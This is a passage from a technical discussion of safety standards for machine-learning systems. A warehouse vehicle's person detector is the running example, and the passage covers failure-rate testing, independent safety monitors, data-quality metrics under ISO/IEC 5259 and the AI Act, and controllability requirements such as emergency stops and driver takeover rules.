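A better objection is that the SIL limits were not designed for such errors. IEC 61508 sets no failure rate for software, and failing to detect a person is neither a component failure nor an ordinary programming mistake. An assessor who accepts this objection still needs another limit on the model's misses. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* suggests giving the model a share of the permitted failure rate, which would make the requirement even stricter than the one calculated here.

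Now suppose that the supplier improves the detector and wants to show by testing that it meets the limit. If it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour and its failures are independent, the probability of no failures in *T* hours is:

*P*(no failures) = e^(−λ*T*)

At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, testers rule out any failure rate that would produce no failures less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting e^(−λ*T*) to 0.05 gives λ*T* = ln 20, or about 3, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*T*. For *n* separate trials without a failure, the upper bound on the probability of failure is similarly about 3/*n*.

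To show a failure rate below one per million hours, the supplier needs about three million hours of operation without a failure. A fleet of 100 vehicles running 20 hours a day accumulates 2,000 hours daily, so the test takes 1,500 days, or 4.1 years. During that time the vehicles encounter people 30 million times and must detect them every time.

A single miss would extend the test to about 4.7 million hours, or six and a half years. Even a detector with a true failure rate of only a tenth of the limit would have a 26 per cent chance of at least one miss during the first three million hours.

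Testing exposes a bad detector much sooner. The original detector would miss about two people a day across the fleet, so a few days should be enough to reject it if someone notices the misses. Engineers judge whether a test has passed by using a source of information called a test oracle, which here could be a second sensor combined with people who review the recordings.

The supplier also has to measure failures per encounter, because accuracy per image can be a poor guide to how often the vehicle will fail to stop. Suppose the model fails to recognise a person in a third of images, and the camera takes 20 images as the vehicle approaches someone. If the errors were independent, the model would fail in all 20 only about once in 3.5 billion encounters. But a crouching worker who looks like a box in one image will probably look like a box in the next, so the model could fail in all 20 far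 more often.

### Why changing conditions weaken the result

The three million hours are evidence about a particular model in particular conditions. Suppose that the detector misses people only in dim aisles, where it misses one in 100,000, and that 1 per cent of encounters at the test site happen there. Overall, it misses one person in ten million, which is the SIL 2 limit. If a customer moves the vehicles to a warehouse where half the encounters are in dim aisles, the rate rises to one in 200,000, which is 50 times the limit, even though the software is unchanged.

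If the supplier retrains the model every six months, the fleet can test each version for only about 365,000 hours. Even with no misses, the upper bound on the failure rate is about eight per million hours. The supplier could argue that the new version is at least as good as the old one and keep the earlier evidence. But without a way to separate the model's behaviours, it is hard to show that improving one has not made another worse.

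The encounters are not fully independent either. If the vehicles meet the same few hundred workers in the same aisles every day, 30 million encounters contain far less information than the same number with different people in different places. The usual formula does not account for this, so its bound may be too optimistic.

Simulation can produce three million hours of driving in much less time, and a developer can fill a simulated warehouse with people who crouch, so it is a good way to look for failures. How well it proves a low failure rate depends on how closely the simulated people, lighting and camera match the real ones, which the supplier has to establish with physical tests.

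### Putting a conventional safety function around the AI

The usual solution is to have a simpler system monitor the equipment and intervene if it leaves safe limits, so that safety doesn't rely on the AI. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* describes an additional monitoring function as a popular safety measure. According to *AI at work* (2021), an ISO/IEC report on trustworthy AI published in 2020 offered little else for safety-critical functions and referred readers to classic safety functions such as light barriers.

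In the warehouse, the supplier could fit a certified laser scanner that stops the vehicle whenever anything enters a protective zone in front of it. The camera model could still plan a smooth path and slow down early for people it recognises. If the model misses someone, the scanner still stops the vehicle. The model moves from usage level A1 to level C, because its mistakes now affect only how often the scanner has to stop the vehicle.

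This makes the safety claim much easier to check. An assessor only needs to establish that the scanner detects an object of a given size at a given distance, not that it recognises people. Engineers can calculate the scanner's hardware failure rate from component data and verify its software against a specification. Retraining the camera model no longer invalidates the main safety evidence, as long as the model cannot switch off the scanner or change its settings.

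The cost is often speed. A vehicle travelling at speed *v*, with a reaction time *t* and a braking deceleration *a*, needs a stopping distance of:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

With a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of one metre per second squared, the vehicle needs three metres to stop from two metres per second, but ten metres from four metres per second. If the scanner is reliable only up to five metres, the vehicle may travel at no more than about 2.7 metres per second, regardless of the camera's range. The vehicle will also stop for loose packaging, because the scanner cannot distinguish a cardboard box from a person.

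ISO/IEC also include architectures that switch away from the AI when a detector finds a problem, and architectures that combine different or redundant components. These can preserve more of the AI's advantages, but the detector may itself be hard to verify. If it uses machine learning to recognise unfamiliar images, its developers face many of the same testing problems.

### When no simple safeguard is available

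A simple safeguard needs something it can measure reliably and a safe action it can take. The warehouse vehicle has both because a scanner can measure distance and stopping is usually safe. A car on a motorway can also measure the distance to an object, but stopping suddenly for every plastic bag would cause collisions. To decide whether to brake, the car has to identify the object, which is the task its designers gave to the AI. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its safeguard has to hand control to a crew member or another system that can keep it flying.

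*An Analysis of ISO 26262* recommends allowing machine learning only in individual components of a car, not in an end-to-end system that turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Most system-safety techniques depend on examining components separately. For instance, engineers can compare a pedestrian detector's output with radar, but if one model does everything, there may be no separate pedestrian detector to check.

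For CV screening, a simple program could block a shortlist if the women's selection rate fell below a set share of the men's. This would limit the software's behaviour in one respect, but somebody would still have to choose the measure and the limit. The safe action is also less obvious than it is for a vehicle, which can be stopped. Blocking the shortlist delays every application and may send the decision back to a manager who is as biased as the software.

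### Turning the advice into standards

ISO and IEC are developing TR 5469 into a three-part technical specification, TS 22440. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* says that a joint working group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. This arrangement is sensible because safety engineers expect to verify a design against requirements that AI developers expect to evolve.

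Part 1 will cover AI inside safety functions, conventional functions that keep an AI system safe, and AI tools used to develop safety functions. ISO and IEC intend developers to use it with existing functional safety standards. Part 1 could therefore leave the required failure rate to IEC 61508 or a product standard and concentrate on the evidence developers of an AI system must provide. ISO and IEC registered the project for Part 1 in May 2024. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

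ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, contains requirements for the car industry. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish before there is full agreement on an International Standard. It covers hardware failures, systematic errors, and cases where an AI system works as designed but its output is still not good enough. The vehicle that misses a crouching worker has the last of these problems, but ISO/PAS 8800 applies only to road vehicles.

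Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers build an assurance argument, similar to a safety case, that the AI does not create unreasonable risk. The standard's contents list includes quantitative targets, metrics and threshold design, which suggests that developers derive the thresholds for their own systems. The standard is more specific than ISO/IEC 5338, and a reviewer can challenge each step of the argument. But two manufacturers could still reach different thresholds for similar pedestrian detectors.

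ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026. On 7 October it registered two parts of a successor, ISO 8800, as projects for full International Standards. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology and application, and later parts can refine them for machine learning and particular uses. If a common threshold for pedestrian detectors is ever set, it is more likely to come from those later parts. Other new industry documents are less demanding. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026), for example, is an information report with no mandatory requirements.

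Aviation's draft standard is stricter about where developers may use machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, formed a joint committee in 2019 to develop it as ARP6983 and ED-324. Their presentation on the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes a first edition limited to models that developers train offline on labelled examples and that do not learn in service. The first edition also excludes any function above level C, so developers cannot use it for software whose failure could be catastrophic. An assessor can check these limits against the hazard analysis and the training method without judging the model's quality.

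Within those limits, the draft sets development objectives according to the effect of a failure. It treats machine-learning safety largely as a matter of meeting performance thresholds, and requirements for performance and data quality come from the design of the wider system. The committee received about 1,800 comments in the first SAE ballot. It aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date. As of early December, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

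Regulators are also developing their own rules. In November 2025, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, proposed general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that a second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's existing guidance adds a second V, covering data management and training, to the V-shaped model of system development. This gives engineers a way to verify the learning process as well as the finished software.

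That guidance also calls for quantifiable limits on how well a model's performance will carry over to new data. The warehouse supplier lacks such limits when a customer moves its vehicles to a darker building. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that researchers on one project are still looking for practical ways to demonstrate these limits, so engineers do not yet have a settled way to verify them.

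The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual applications. Collins Aerospace, an equipment maker, proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who makes the decision. The network is at level D because its failure would have only a minor effect. The company documented the conditions of use, the training data and the test results, and the FAA approved a method for showing compliance. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers can presumably check its recommendations against the algorithm's. The developers of the warehouse vehicle's camera model have no such algorithm.

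## What data-quality standards can require

A camera model learns from example images, which largely take the place of the written specification used for ordinary software. A standard that set limits on the quality of those images could therefore make the warehouse vehicle's detector easier to check. The ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for machine learning includes formulas for scoring data quality. This brings it closer to checkable requirements than the risk-management guidelines are, but each organisation decides what score is good enough.

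### The parts of ISO/IEC 5259

Part 1 is a 19-page overview with vocabulary and examples, which ISO/IEC (2024) calls the foundation for understanding the other parts. The series ties data quality to the user's own needs. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition, which says data have quality if they "fulfill the organization's data requirements for a specific context". One supplier might require 90 per cent of its labels to be right and another 99.9 per cent, and both could truthfully say their data meet the definition.

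Part 2 contains the measures. Its contents list names 23 characteristics (ISO/IEC, 2024). Some, such as accuracy and completeness, come from older standards for data of any kind, while others, such as balance, diversity and representativeness, were added for analytics and machine learning. Organisations may extend or modify the list. Part 2 also covers how to report the results.

CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2024) contains requirements for managing data quality, so an auditor can check an organisation against it. But it "does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics". The auditor could object if the organisation had no procedure for finding bad labels, but the standard sets no limit on the number of bad labels.

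Part 4 describes the process. According to iTeh Standards, it includes guidance on labelling the examples a model learns from, and on kinds of machine learning that need few or no labels. Part 5 covers governance, meaning how an organisation's leaders direct and oversee this work. In February 2026, the trade union confederation ETUC reported that a sixth part, on visualising the results of data quality measures, was out for ballot.

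Part 2 became a European standard in 2025. The Estonian standards body lists no directive or regulation that the standard supports (EVS, 2025), so using it gives a company no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### What the formulas measure

Most of the measures are simple ratios, as Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, explain:

*X* = *A* / *B*

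Here *B* is the number of elements to which a requirement applies, and *A* is the number that meet it. For label accuracy, *B* would be the number of labels checked and *A* the number that were correct. If reviewers check 1,000 labels and find ten wrong, the score is 99 per cent.

The calculation is simple, but someone has to decide which labels are correct. If only a worker's elbow shows from behind a pallet, one reviewer may expect the label "person" and another may not. Jung and colleagues find the same gap in the measure for syntactic accuracy, which counts the values that have the correct form but includes no method for recognising them. They report that organisations hardly use the measures, partly because of this gap.

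A high score can also hide a dangerous pattern of errors. Suppose the supplier has 100,000 labelled images of people, 2,000 of whom are crouching. A score of 99 per cent allows 1,000 wrong labels. If all of these are crouching workers labelled as boxes, half of the crouching workers have the wrong label. In test data, these errors would make the detector look better than it is, because mistaking one of the mislabelled workers for a box would count as correct.

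Several formulas measure completeness. One divides the number of filled cells in a table by the total number of cells, and another divides the number of rows without gaps by the total number of rows. If a table lists 1,000 job applicants with 20 fields each, and half the applicants have left one field empty, the first formula gives 97.5 per cent (19,500 / 20,000) and the second gives 50 per cent (500 / 1,000). A company that promised "95 per cent completeness" could pass or fail depending on which formula it chose.

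Neither formula would show that some kinds of applicant are missing from the table. To find that out, the company needs to compare the data with an outside source. Part 2 has a measure of representativeness, though its formula is not in the free preview. The final draft (ISO/IEC, 2024) defines the target population as the one "to which inferences are to be made". The organisation has to identify this population and find out its composition. Jung and colleagues describe a related measure that compares the distribution of values in the data with a reference distribution, which the user must also supply.

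Some measures could make a detector less safe if applied carelessly. The "risk of inaccuracy" measure gives a better score to data with fewer outliers, or unusual values. That makes sense when the outlier is an error, such as an applicant's recorded age of 210. But a crouching worker is also unusual, and a team that deleted unusual images to improve its score could remove the examples the detector most needs.

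The measures are still useful. Jung and colleagues turned 20 of them into software that derives rules for good data from a clean reference dataset. When they added errors to other datasets, its scores fell steadily, and so did the performance of models that used the data. This suggests that a falling score is a good warning sign, but it does not show which score is safe. A supplier without a clean reference dataset would also have to write the rules by hand or buy a reference dataset.

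### How a flawless test set can mislead

Suppose that the supplier tests its detector on 100,000 recorded encounters with people. In 2 per cent of them the person is crouching. The detector misses 0.25 per cent of crouching people and 0.005 per cent of everyone else, so its overall miss rate is:

0.02 × 0.0025 + 0.98 × 0.00005 = 0.000099

That is about one in 10,000, the figure on which Firm A and Firm B based their decisions. But if the customer's warehouse has many low shelves, people may be crouching in 10 per cent of real encounters:

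0.10 × 0.0025 + 0.90 × 0.00005 = 0.000295

The detector now misses about three people in 10,000. If one miss in 100 still ends in contact, Firm A's 100 vehicles touch someone about 22 times a year instead of seven. That is about one contact per vehicle every 4.6 years, which breaks Firm A's own limit of one in ten years. The vehicles would exceed that limit if crouching people made up more than about 3.6 per cent of encounters. The real threshold is probably lower, since someone crouching cannot step aside as quickly.

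Even if every recording in the test set were sharp, complete and correctly labelled, no check of the dataset alone would reveal the problem, because finding it requires knowing how often people crouch in the customer's warehouse.

Comparing the two distributions would reveal the difference, but a limit on the difference might not help. A common measure of the distance between two distributions is half the sum of the differences in each group's share. Here it is (0.08 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. A team could consider 0.08 small and set its limit at 0.1, even though this difference triples the miss rate. How much a difference matters depends on how badly the detector performs on the group concerned.

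A better requirement would be for the supplier to report the miss rate for each group separately. The customer could then count how often its workers crouch and calculate the miss rate for its own warehouse, as above, without a new test. This works only if the supplier has identified posture as relevant and recorded it for every encounter.

The supplier also needs enough encounters in each group to estimate that group's miss rate precisely. In the test above, 2,000 of the 100,000 encounters involve crouching people, and the detector misses about five. With so few misses, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 0.08 to 0.58 per cent. If half of the encounters involved crouching people, the detector would miss about 125, and the interval would narrow to between about 0.21 and 0.30 per cent.

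The second test set is much more informative, even though it is much less representative of any normal warehouse. Part 2 lists balance and representativeness as separate characteristics, and they can conflict. It would therefore be a mistake to require every test set to have the same mix of people as the real world, provided that the supplier reports results by group and weights them by each group's real-world share.

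Getting the extra recordings takes deliberate effort. Reis and colleagues point out that ordinary driving produces huge amounts of data on common situations and very little on rare or dangerous ones. They propose that vehicles select which scenes to record while driving, based on what the dataset still lacks. A warehouse supplier could do the same for crouching workers, but it would also need to count every encounter, recorded or not, because the selected recordings would no longer show how common crouching is.

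### Where data standards do set limits

Aviation has set numerical limits on data errors. Its databases contain items such as the positions of runways and obstacles, and the international rules sort these items into three integrity classes according to what could happen if a pilot or an aircraft system used a corrupted value. Older editions of the rules gave each class a maximum probability of corruption:

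| Integrity class | Likelihood that a corrupted value puts the flight at severe risk | Maximum probability of corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | High | 1 in 100 million |
| Essential | Low | 1 in 100,000 |
| Routine | Very low | 1 in 1,000 |

The rules also set how accurate each item must be. A surveyor must locate the end of a runway, a critical item, to within one metre, but the point that marks an airport's general position, a routine item, only to within 30 metres.

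These limits work because the data have a fixed use and a correct value. Navigators use a runway's position to find the runway, and another surveyor can measure it again. Nobody could test for one error in 100 million by counting errors, but engineers can protect the data with a checksum, a number calculated from the data that almost always changes if the data change. A 32-bit checksum fails to detect a random change only about once in 4.3 billion cases. It can't detect a surveyor's mistake that was already in the data when it was calculated, so the rules need both the survey and the checksum.

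Engineers have tried to extend this approach to machine learning. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) describes a proposed standard that builds on ED-76A/DO-200B, the aviation industry's standard for processing aeronautical data. The proposal adds rules on labelling, bias, representativeness and splitting data into training, validation and test sets. One rule, which an assessor can check, is that the validation and test sets must not overlap. But the recommendations are still partial, and representativeness in particular needs more investigation, according to *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021), which presents them. Unlike a runway's position, which has one true value, the right share of crouching people in a dataset differs from one warehouse to the next.

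Biometric images also have a narrow use, establishing whether two samples come from the same person. The ISO/IEC 29794 series on the quality of biometric samples has separate parts for fingerprints, faces and irises because each has different faults, such as a smudged fingerprint or a turned head. ANSI's *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026) lists a proposal for another part, on images of blood vessels. The quality scores run from 0 to 100, and the authority that collects the images can choose a pass mark. Format standards set some limits directly. For passport photographs, they call for about 90 pixels between the centres of the eyes and a head turned no more than five degrees from the camera.

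Researchers can test such limits by running pairs of images known to show the same person through matching software and checking whether images with low quality scores fail to match more often. If they do, a border agency can choose a pass mark by weighing those failures against the trouble of taking new photographs.

However, these aviation and biometric limits apply to single items, so a collection of a million passport photographs could meet them even if almost all the photographs were of men. The European rules for HIV tests are closer to what the warehouse vehicle needs because they specify the make-up of the test set, including a minimum number of specimens for each type of the virus. A standard for driverless trucks could similarly require a minimum number of encounters with crouching people.

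### What Article 10 of the AI Act requires

Article 10 applies to the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems. The data must suit the system's intended purpose and be "sufficiently representative". Providers must also keep the data free of errors and gaps "to the best extent possible". The data must have appropriate statistical properties, including for the groups of people the system is meant to be used on. Providers must also take account of the geographical, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used, so CVs from one country may not be enough to train recruitment software for another.

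The obligation is clear, but it lacks a clear criterion for compliance. An assessor cannot tell from the words "sufficiently representative" whether 2 per cent is a large enough share of crouching people. The other phrase is also open-ended. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 wrong labels and each full review finds 90 per cent of those that remain. The first review corrects 900, the second 90 and the third nine, at about the same cost each time. A fourth review would still be possible, so an assessor has to judge when the provider may stop.

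The rest of Article 10 is easier to check. Providers must follow suitable practices for matters such as the data's origin, labelling and cleaning, their assumptions about what the data represent, and any remaining gaps. They must also look for and take steps against biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights. An assessor can ask for the records and compare them with a sample of the data.

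Checking for bias can require sensitive data. The CV-screening company cannot tell whether its software disadvantages an ethnic minority without some data on applicants' ethnic origin. The 2026 amendment to the Act keeps the quality criteria in Article 10 unchanged but moves the permission to use such data to a new Article 4a. The company may use the data only if strictly necessary and if other data would not suffice, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends. After that, nobody can repeat the measurement on the original data, so an auditor may have to rely on the company's records.

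Under the same amendment, Article 10 will not apply directly to the warehouse vehicle, because machinery now follows its own EU regulation. The Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to that regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards exist for those requirements, manufacturers may rely on the harmonised standards written for the AI Act, so the data standard could still matter to the vehicle's supplier.

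### What prEN 18284 adds

That data standard is the draft prEN 18284, which Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) lists as "Quality and governance of datasets in AI". ETUC reports that it will contain requirements as well as guidance, and will define metrics and a methodology for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. If the final text requires every provider to use the same metric in the same way, their scores will at least be comparable.

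A June 2025 outline by Davenport, who convened the drafting group, lists clauses on governance, raw data, labels, the release of datasets, their maintenance and retirement, and their use in AI (*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, 2025). The clause on use in AI includes the "semantic independence" of test data. The outline does not define the term, but it presumably goes beyond a ban on duplicate files. For example, two video frames taken a tenth of a second apart are different files that show the same worker in the same pose. If one is in the training data and the other in the test data, the model is tested on an image almost identical to one it was trained on. A rule that the test data must come from different warehouses than the training data would prevent this, and an assessor could verify compliance from the recording logs.

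The group was not then drafting rules on the use of sensitive data. Davenport explains that the law permits this use under certain conditions but does not require it, and asks how anyone would standardise "strictly necessary". The outline of the companion standard on bias has a similar difficulty, since its entry for measures of bias is marked "help welcomed".

Public descriptions of prEN 18284 mention metrics but no pass thresholds, and the European Commission does not insist on thresholds for every use. In its request, the Commission accepts that standards cannot always consider each intended purpose, and asks that they offer at least a range of technical solutions for providers to choose from. That is realistic for a standard that has to cover both CVs and camera images, but it leaves the provider to interpret "sufficiently".

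### Rules for every system and rules for one use

A general standard could still require much more than ISO/IEC 5259 does. The dividing line is whether a requirement needs a fact about a particular use:

| Subject | What a standard for all AI systems could require | What a standard for warehouse vehicles could add |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the data | A record of the source, date and conditions of collection | Images from a camera at the height of the vehicle's own |
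| Labels | Written labelling rules and a measured error rate from a random sample | A maximum error rate for crouching people |
| Test data | Proof that they are independent of the training data | Recordings from warehouses that do not appear in the training data |
| Representativeness | A named target population and a comparison with it | A list of postures and lighting conditions, with a minimum number of encounters for each |
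| Results | Error rates for each relevant group, with their uncertainty | A maximum miss rate for each group |

The requirements in the middle column can all be made checkable. An outsider can repeat the measurement of label errors if the standard fixes the sample size and how reviewers settle disagreements. If reviewers find no mistakes in 3,000 randomly chosen labels, the error rate is, by the usual approximation, below about one in 1,000. To find crouching workers labelled as boxes, they would have to sample images labelled as boxes as well as those labelled as people.

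Filling in the right-hand column requires a committee that knows warehouses. It could send observers to several sites to count how often people crouch, then set minimum numbers with some margin. The task is fairly straightforward, though it would cost money, take time, and have to be repeated as warehouses changed.

Observation would settle less for CV screening. Suppose that women make up 20 per cent of an employer's past applicants for engineering jobs and 30 per cent of qualified engineers in the region. A dataset in which 20 per cent of the CVs come from women represents the past applicants but not the region's qualified engineers. If the employer's reputation has discouraged women from applying, past applicants are a poor guide to who would apply under fairer conditions. A general standard can require the company to name the population it chose and give its reasons, but an assessor who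 would have chosen the other population could not prove the company wrong by measurement.

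## What controllability requirements can specify

Better data can make the warehouse vehicle's detector miss fewer people, but it will still miss some, so users need a way to stop the vehicle or take over. An AI system is controllable if a human or other external agent can intervene in its functioning. Standards can set numerical requirements for much of controllability, such as how quickly a machine must stop or how long a car must wait for its driver to take the wheel, but it is much harder to specify that the person will notice a problem and respond well.

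### States, control points and controllers

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) describes an AI system as a set of states with transitions between them. A system is controllable if it can show its state to a controller and change state as the controller instructs. The controller may be an authorised human or another external agent, so a separate safety system that halts a vehicle could count as one.

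A simple version of the warehouse vehicle has five states:

| State | What the vehicle does | How it leaves the state |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic driving | Follows its route | A stop command, an obstacle or a fault makes it brake |
| Stopping | Brakes | It reaches a standstill |
| Stopped | Stands still with its brakes on | A supervisor takes control or orders a restart |
| Manual driving | Moves only on the supervisor's commands | The supervisor releases control or the signal fails, and it brakes |
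| Out of control | Ignores commands | An independent system cuts the motor's power |

ISO/IEC define a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. They count all other states, including uncertain ones, as unsafe. A stopped vehicle is usually in a safe state, but not if it is blocking a fire exit. Safety also differs from correct operation. A vehicle that stops for an empty box is safe even though it has failed to work as specified. One that drives across a wet floor at its specified speed may be working as specified and still be dangerous.

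ISO/IEC recommend that each state last long enough to test, that qualified people be able to observe it, and that defined operations lead into it. Engineers can meet these recommendations for the vehicle's motor and brakes. Meeting them is harder for the camera model because, as ISO/IEC concede, a deep-learning system can always have states that its developers have not identified.

A control point is a part of the interface where a controller can act, such as a switch or a software function. The vehicle might have control points for speed, steering, brakes and the size of the scanner's protective zone. A controller's span of control is the set of control points that the controller can use for a given purpose. A floor supervisor's span might include speed, steering and brakes, while only a safety technician can change the protective zone.

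### One handover

Suppose a lamp fails and the camera image becomes too dark. The vehicle brakes, enters the "stopped" state and alerts a supervisor, who walks over and presses "take control" on a tablet. The supervisor takes over the control points for speed and steering, which ISO/IEC call engagement of control. The driving software releases the same control points, which is disengagement. Together these make up a transfer of control, which does not itself move the vehicle.

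The tablet then confirms that the supervisor has control. ISO/IEC mention this confirmation as a possible part of engagement. Without it, the supervisor and the software might both try to steer, or each might leave the steering to the other. A tester could check for the first problem by sending commands from both at once and seeing whether the vehicle responds to only one.

After the supervisor drives the vehicle to a lit aisle and releases it, the vehicle should not set off at once, because the supervisor may still be standing in front of it. SIST's *Safety of machinery* (2018), the Slovenian edition of ISO 14118, specifies design measures against unexpected start-up so that people can safely enter a machine's hazard zone. The vehicle should likewise stay in the "stopped" state until the supervisor gives a separate restart command.

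TS 8200 also covers the resources that control uses, including time and energy, and its effects on the surroundings. If a handover takes 90 seconds and each of 100 vehicles needs three a day, supervisors spend 7.5 hours a day on handovers, and the stopped vehicles block aisles. These burdens also affect safety, because a manager who finds the handovers too disruptive may be tempted to let the vehicles drive in darker aisles.

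### About a page of requirements

TS 8200 is "primarily intended as a guidance", according to its introduction. But as a Technical Specification it may contain requirements, and one clause is headed "Requirements on controllability of AI systems". This clause takes up about one of the document's 34 pages and is divided between general requirements and requirements for systems that continue to learn. The next clause covers levels of controllability. The free samples end before both clauses, so their wording is not public.

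Even if a standard defined levels of controllability, someone would still have to decide which level each use needs before a supplier could know how controllable its vehicle must be. ISO 3691-4, for example, sets performance levels for driverless trucks. The contents list of TS 8200 has no clause that assigns levels to uses, and the document is meant for organisations of every type.

The public clauses are mostly recommendations. For example, designers "should" identify the target states, and testers "should" verify that the system can reach them. Ideally, control passes to the new controller "within reasonable time, space, energy and complexity limits". For the warehouse vehicle, one assessor might consider two seconds reasonable and another 20.

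The original proposal was slightly closer to a safety standard. As reproduced by BSI, the British standards body, it referred to guiding systems to behave "within functional safety limits", but the corresponding sentence in the published text omits those words. Russia adopted a national version of an earlier draft. The catalogue entry for that version, Rostekhregulirovanie's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2023), classifies it as a process standard.

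The clause on verification and validation distinguishes functional from non-functional testing. For the vehicle, a functional test might check that it stops on command, and a non-functional test might measure how long it takes. Another section covers retrospective validation, and two annexes give examples of how to document the results. A product standard could add the speeds, loads and time limits to this structure.

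### What car engineers mean by controllability

ISO 26262 uses "controllability" to mean how likely drivers and other people are to avoid harm after a fault, and it is one of the standard's three ratings for hazardous events. An event is "simply controllable" if at least 99 per cent of those people can usually avoid harm, "normally controllable" if at least 90 per cent can, and "difficult to control or uncontrollable" if fewer can.

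A system can be highly controllable in one sense and barely controllable in the other. The warehouse vehicle might obey every stop command within a tenth of a second, which makes it controllable in the sense of TS 8200. But if it comes round a corner at full speed, a worker may have no time to press the button or step aside, so the event is barely controllable in the sense of ISO 26262. A supplier that advertises "high controllability" should state which sense it means.

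Controllability in the ISO 26262 sense has the advantage of being a proportion that engineers can estimate by testing volunteers. If 20 test drivers all cope with a fault, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that at least about 85 per cent of such drivers would. ISO 26262 accepts this as support for the 90 per cent grade. Demonstrating 90 per cent at the same confidence would require 29 successes out of 29, and demonstrating 99 per cent would require 299 out of 299. Engineers seldom test that many people, so the higher grade usually depends on judgement.

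### Emergency stops

Machinery standards are most prescriptive about the emergency stop. ISO 13850 requires the function to be available at all times and to override all other functions. The button is red on a yellow background. Releasing it must not restart the machine, but only allow someone to restart it. The parts of the control system that perform the function must reach at least performance level c, one step below the level that ISO 3691-4 sets for detecting people.

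IEC 60204-1, the standard for machines' electrical equipment, divides stops into three categories. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 uses the power to brake and then cuts it. Category 2 leaves the power on after the machine has stopped, so an emergency stop may not use it. A supplier would probably choose category 1 for a vehicle with a tall load, because an uncontrolled stop might tip the load over. An assessor can check all this with the circuit diagram and a few tests.

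Neither standard sets one stopping time for all machines, since a small robot arm can stop much faster than a loaded truck. ISO 13855 offers a way round this for machines with sensors that detect approaching people:

*S* = *KT* + *C*

Here *S* is the minimum distance between the sensor and the danger, *K* is the person's speed, *T* is the total stopping time, and *C* allows for how far someone can reach before the sensor detects them. At the standard walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a machine that stops in half a second needs its sensor at least 0.8 metres plus *C* from the danger. A machine that takes longer to stop can also comply if its sensor is further away. The formula is the same for every machine, and two assessors who measure the same stopping time should get the same distance.

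An emergency stop needs somebody to press it, which is why ISO 13850 treats it only as a supplement to other safeguards. A wireless stop button also needs a working signal. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) lists two-way communication links among the key requirements for remote control, and TS 8200 gives interrupted communication as one reason a system can go out of control. IEC 60204-1 requires a wirelessly controlled machine to stop automatically when it loses the signal, if that loss could be dangerous.

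### Handing a car back to its driver

Stopping on a motorway is often a poor response, so a self-driving car may need to return control to a human. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It originally limited them to 60 kilometres per hour, but amendments raised the limit to 130 and allowed lane changes.

When the system reaches its limits, it prompts the driver to take over. Within four seconds it must intensify the warning and add something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, turning on its hazard lights and slowing to a standstill. It must wait at least ten seconds after the first warning before beginning the manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has a severe fault. It should normally brake at no more than four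 metres per second squared.

These times also determine what the automation must be able to do. At 130 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds and another 160 metres while braking to a standstill at the normal deceleration limit. The automation therefore has to control the car safely for about half a kilometre after requesting that the driver take over. The regulation is prescriptive partly because it doesn't rely on the driver responding.

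The car must also check that the driver is available. It may treat the driver as available only if at least two separate signs, such as eye movements or use of the controls, have confirmed it in the past 30 seconds. Whichever sensors the manufacturer chooses, a tester can check this requirement by sitting still with closed eyes and seeing whether the warning comes on.

The UN's rules become less specific as their scope widens. Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers assistance systems whose drivers must keep watching the road, and sets time limits for warning those who look away. The UN's vehicle experts drafted a broader regulation on automated driving systems for adoption in 2026. It relies heavily on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and monitoring of cars in use. That seems reasonable because the regulation covers both private cars and driverless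 taxis, and a rule such as a ten-second wait for the driver could not apply to the taxis.

### How quickly people take over

Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to take back control of an automated car, but not all. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people to do this in a simulated car at 113 kilometres per hour when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with no other task and 6.1 seconds for those with one. A standard based on the median would have given the slowest drivers too little time, which is a good reason to require a fallback manoeuvre.

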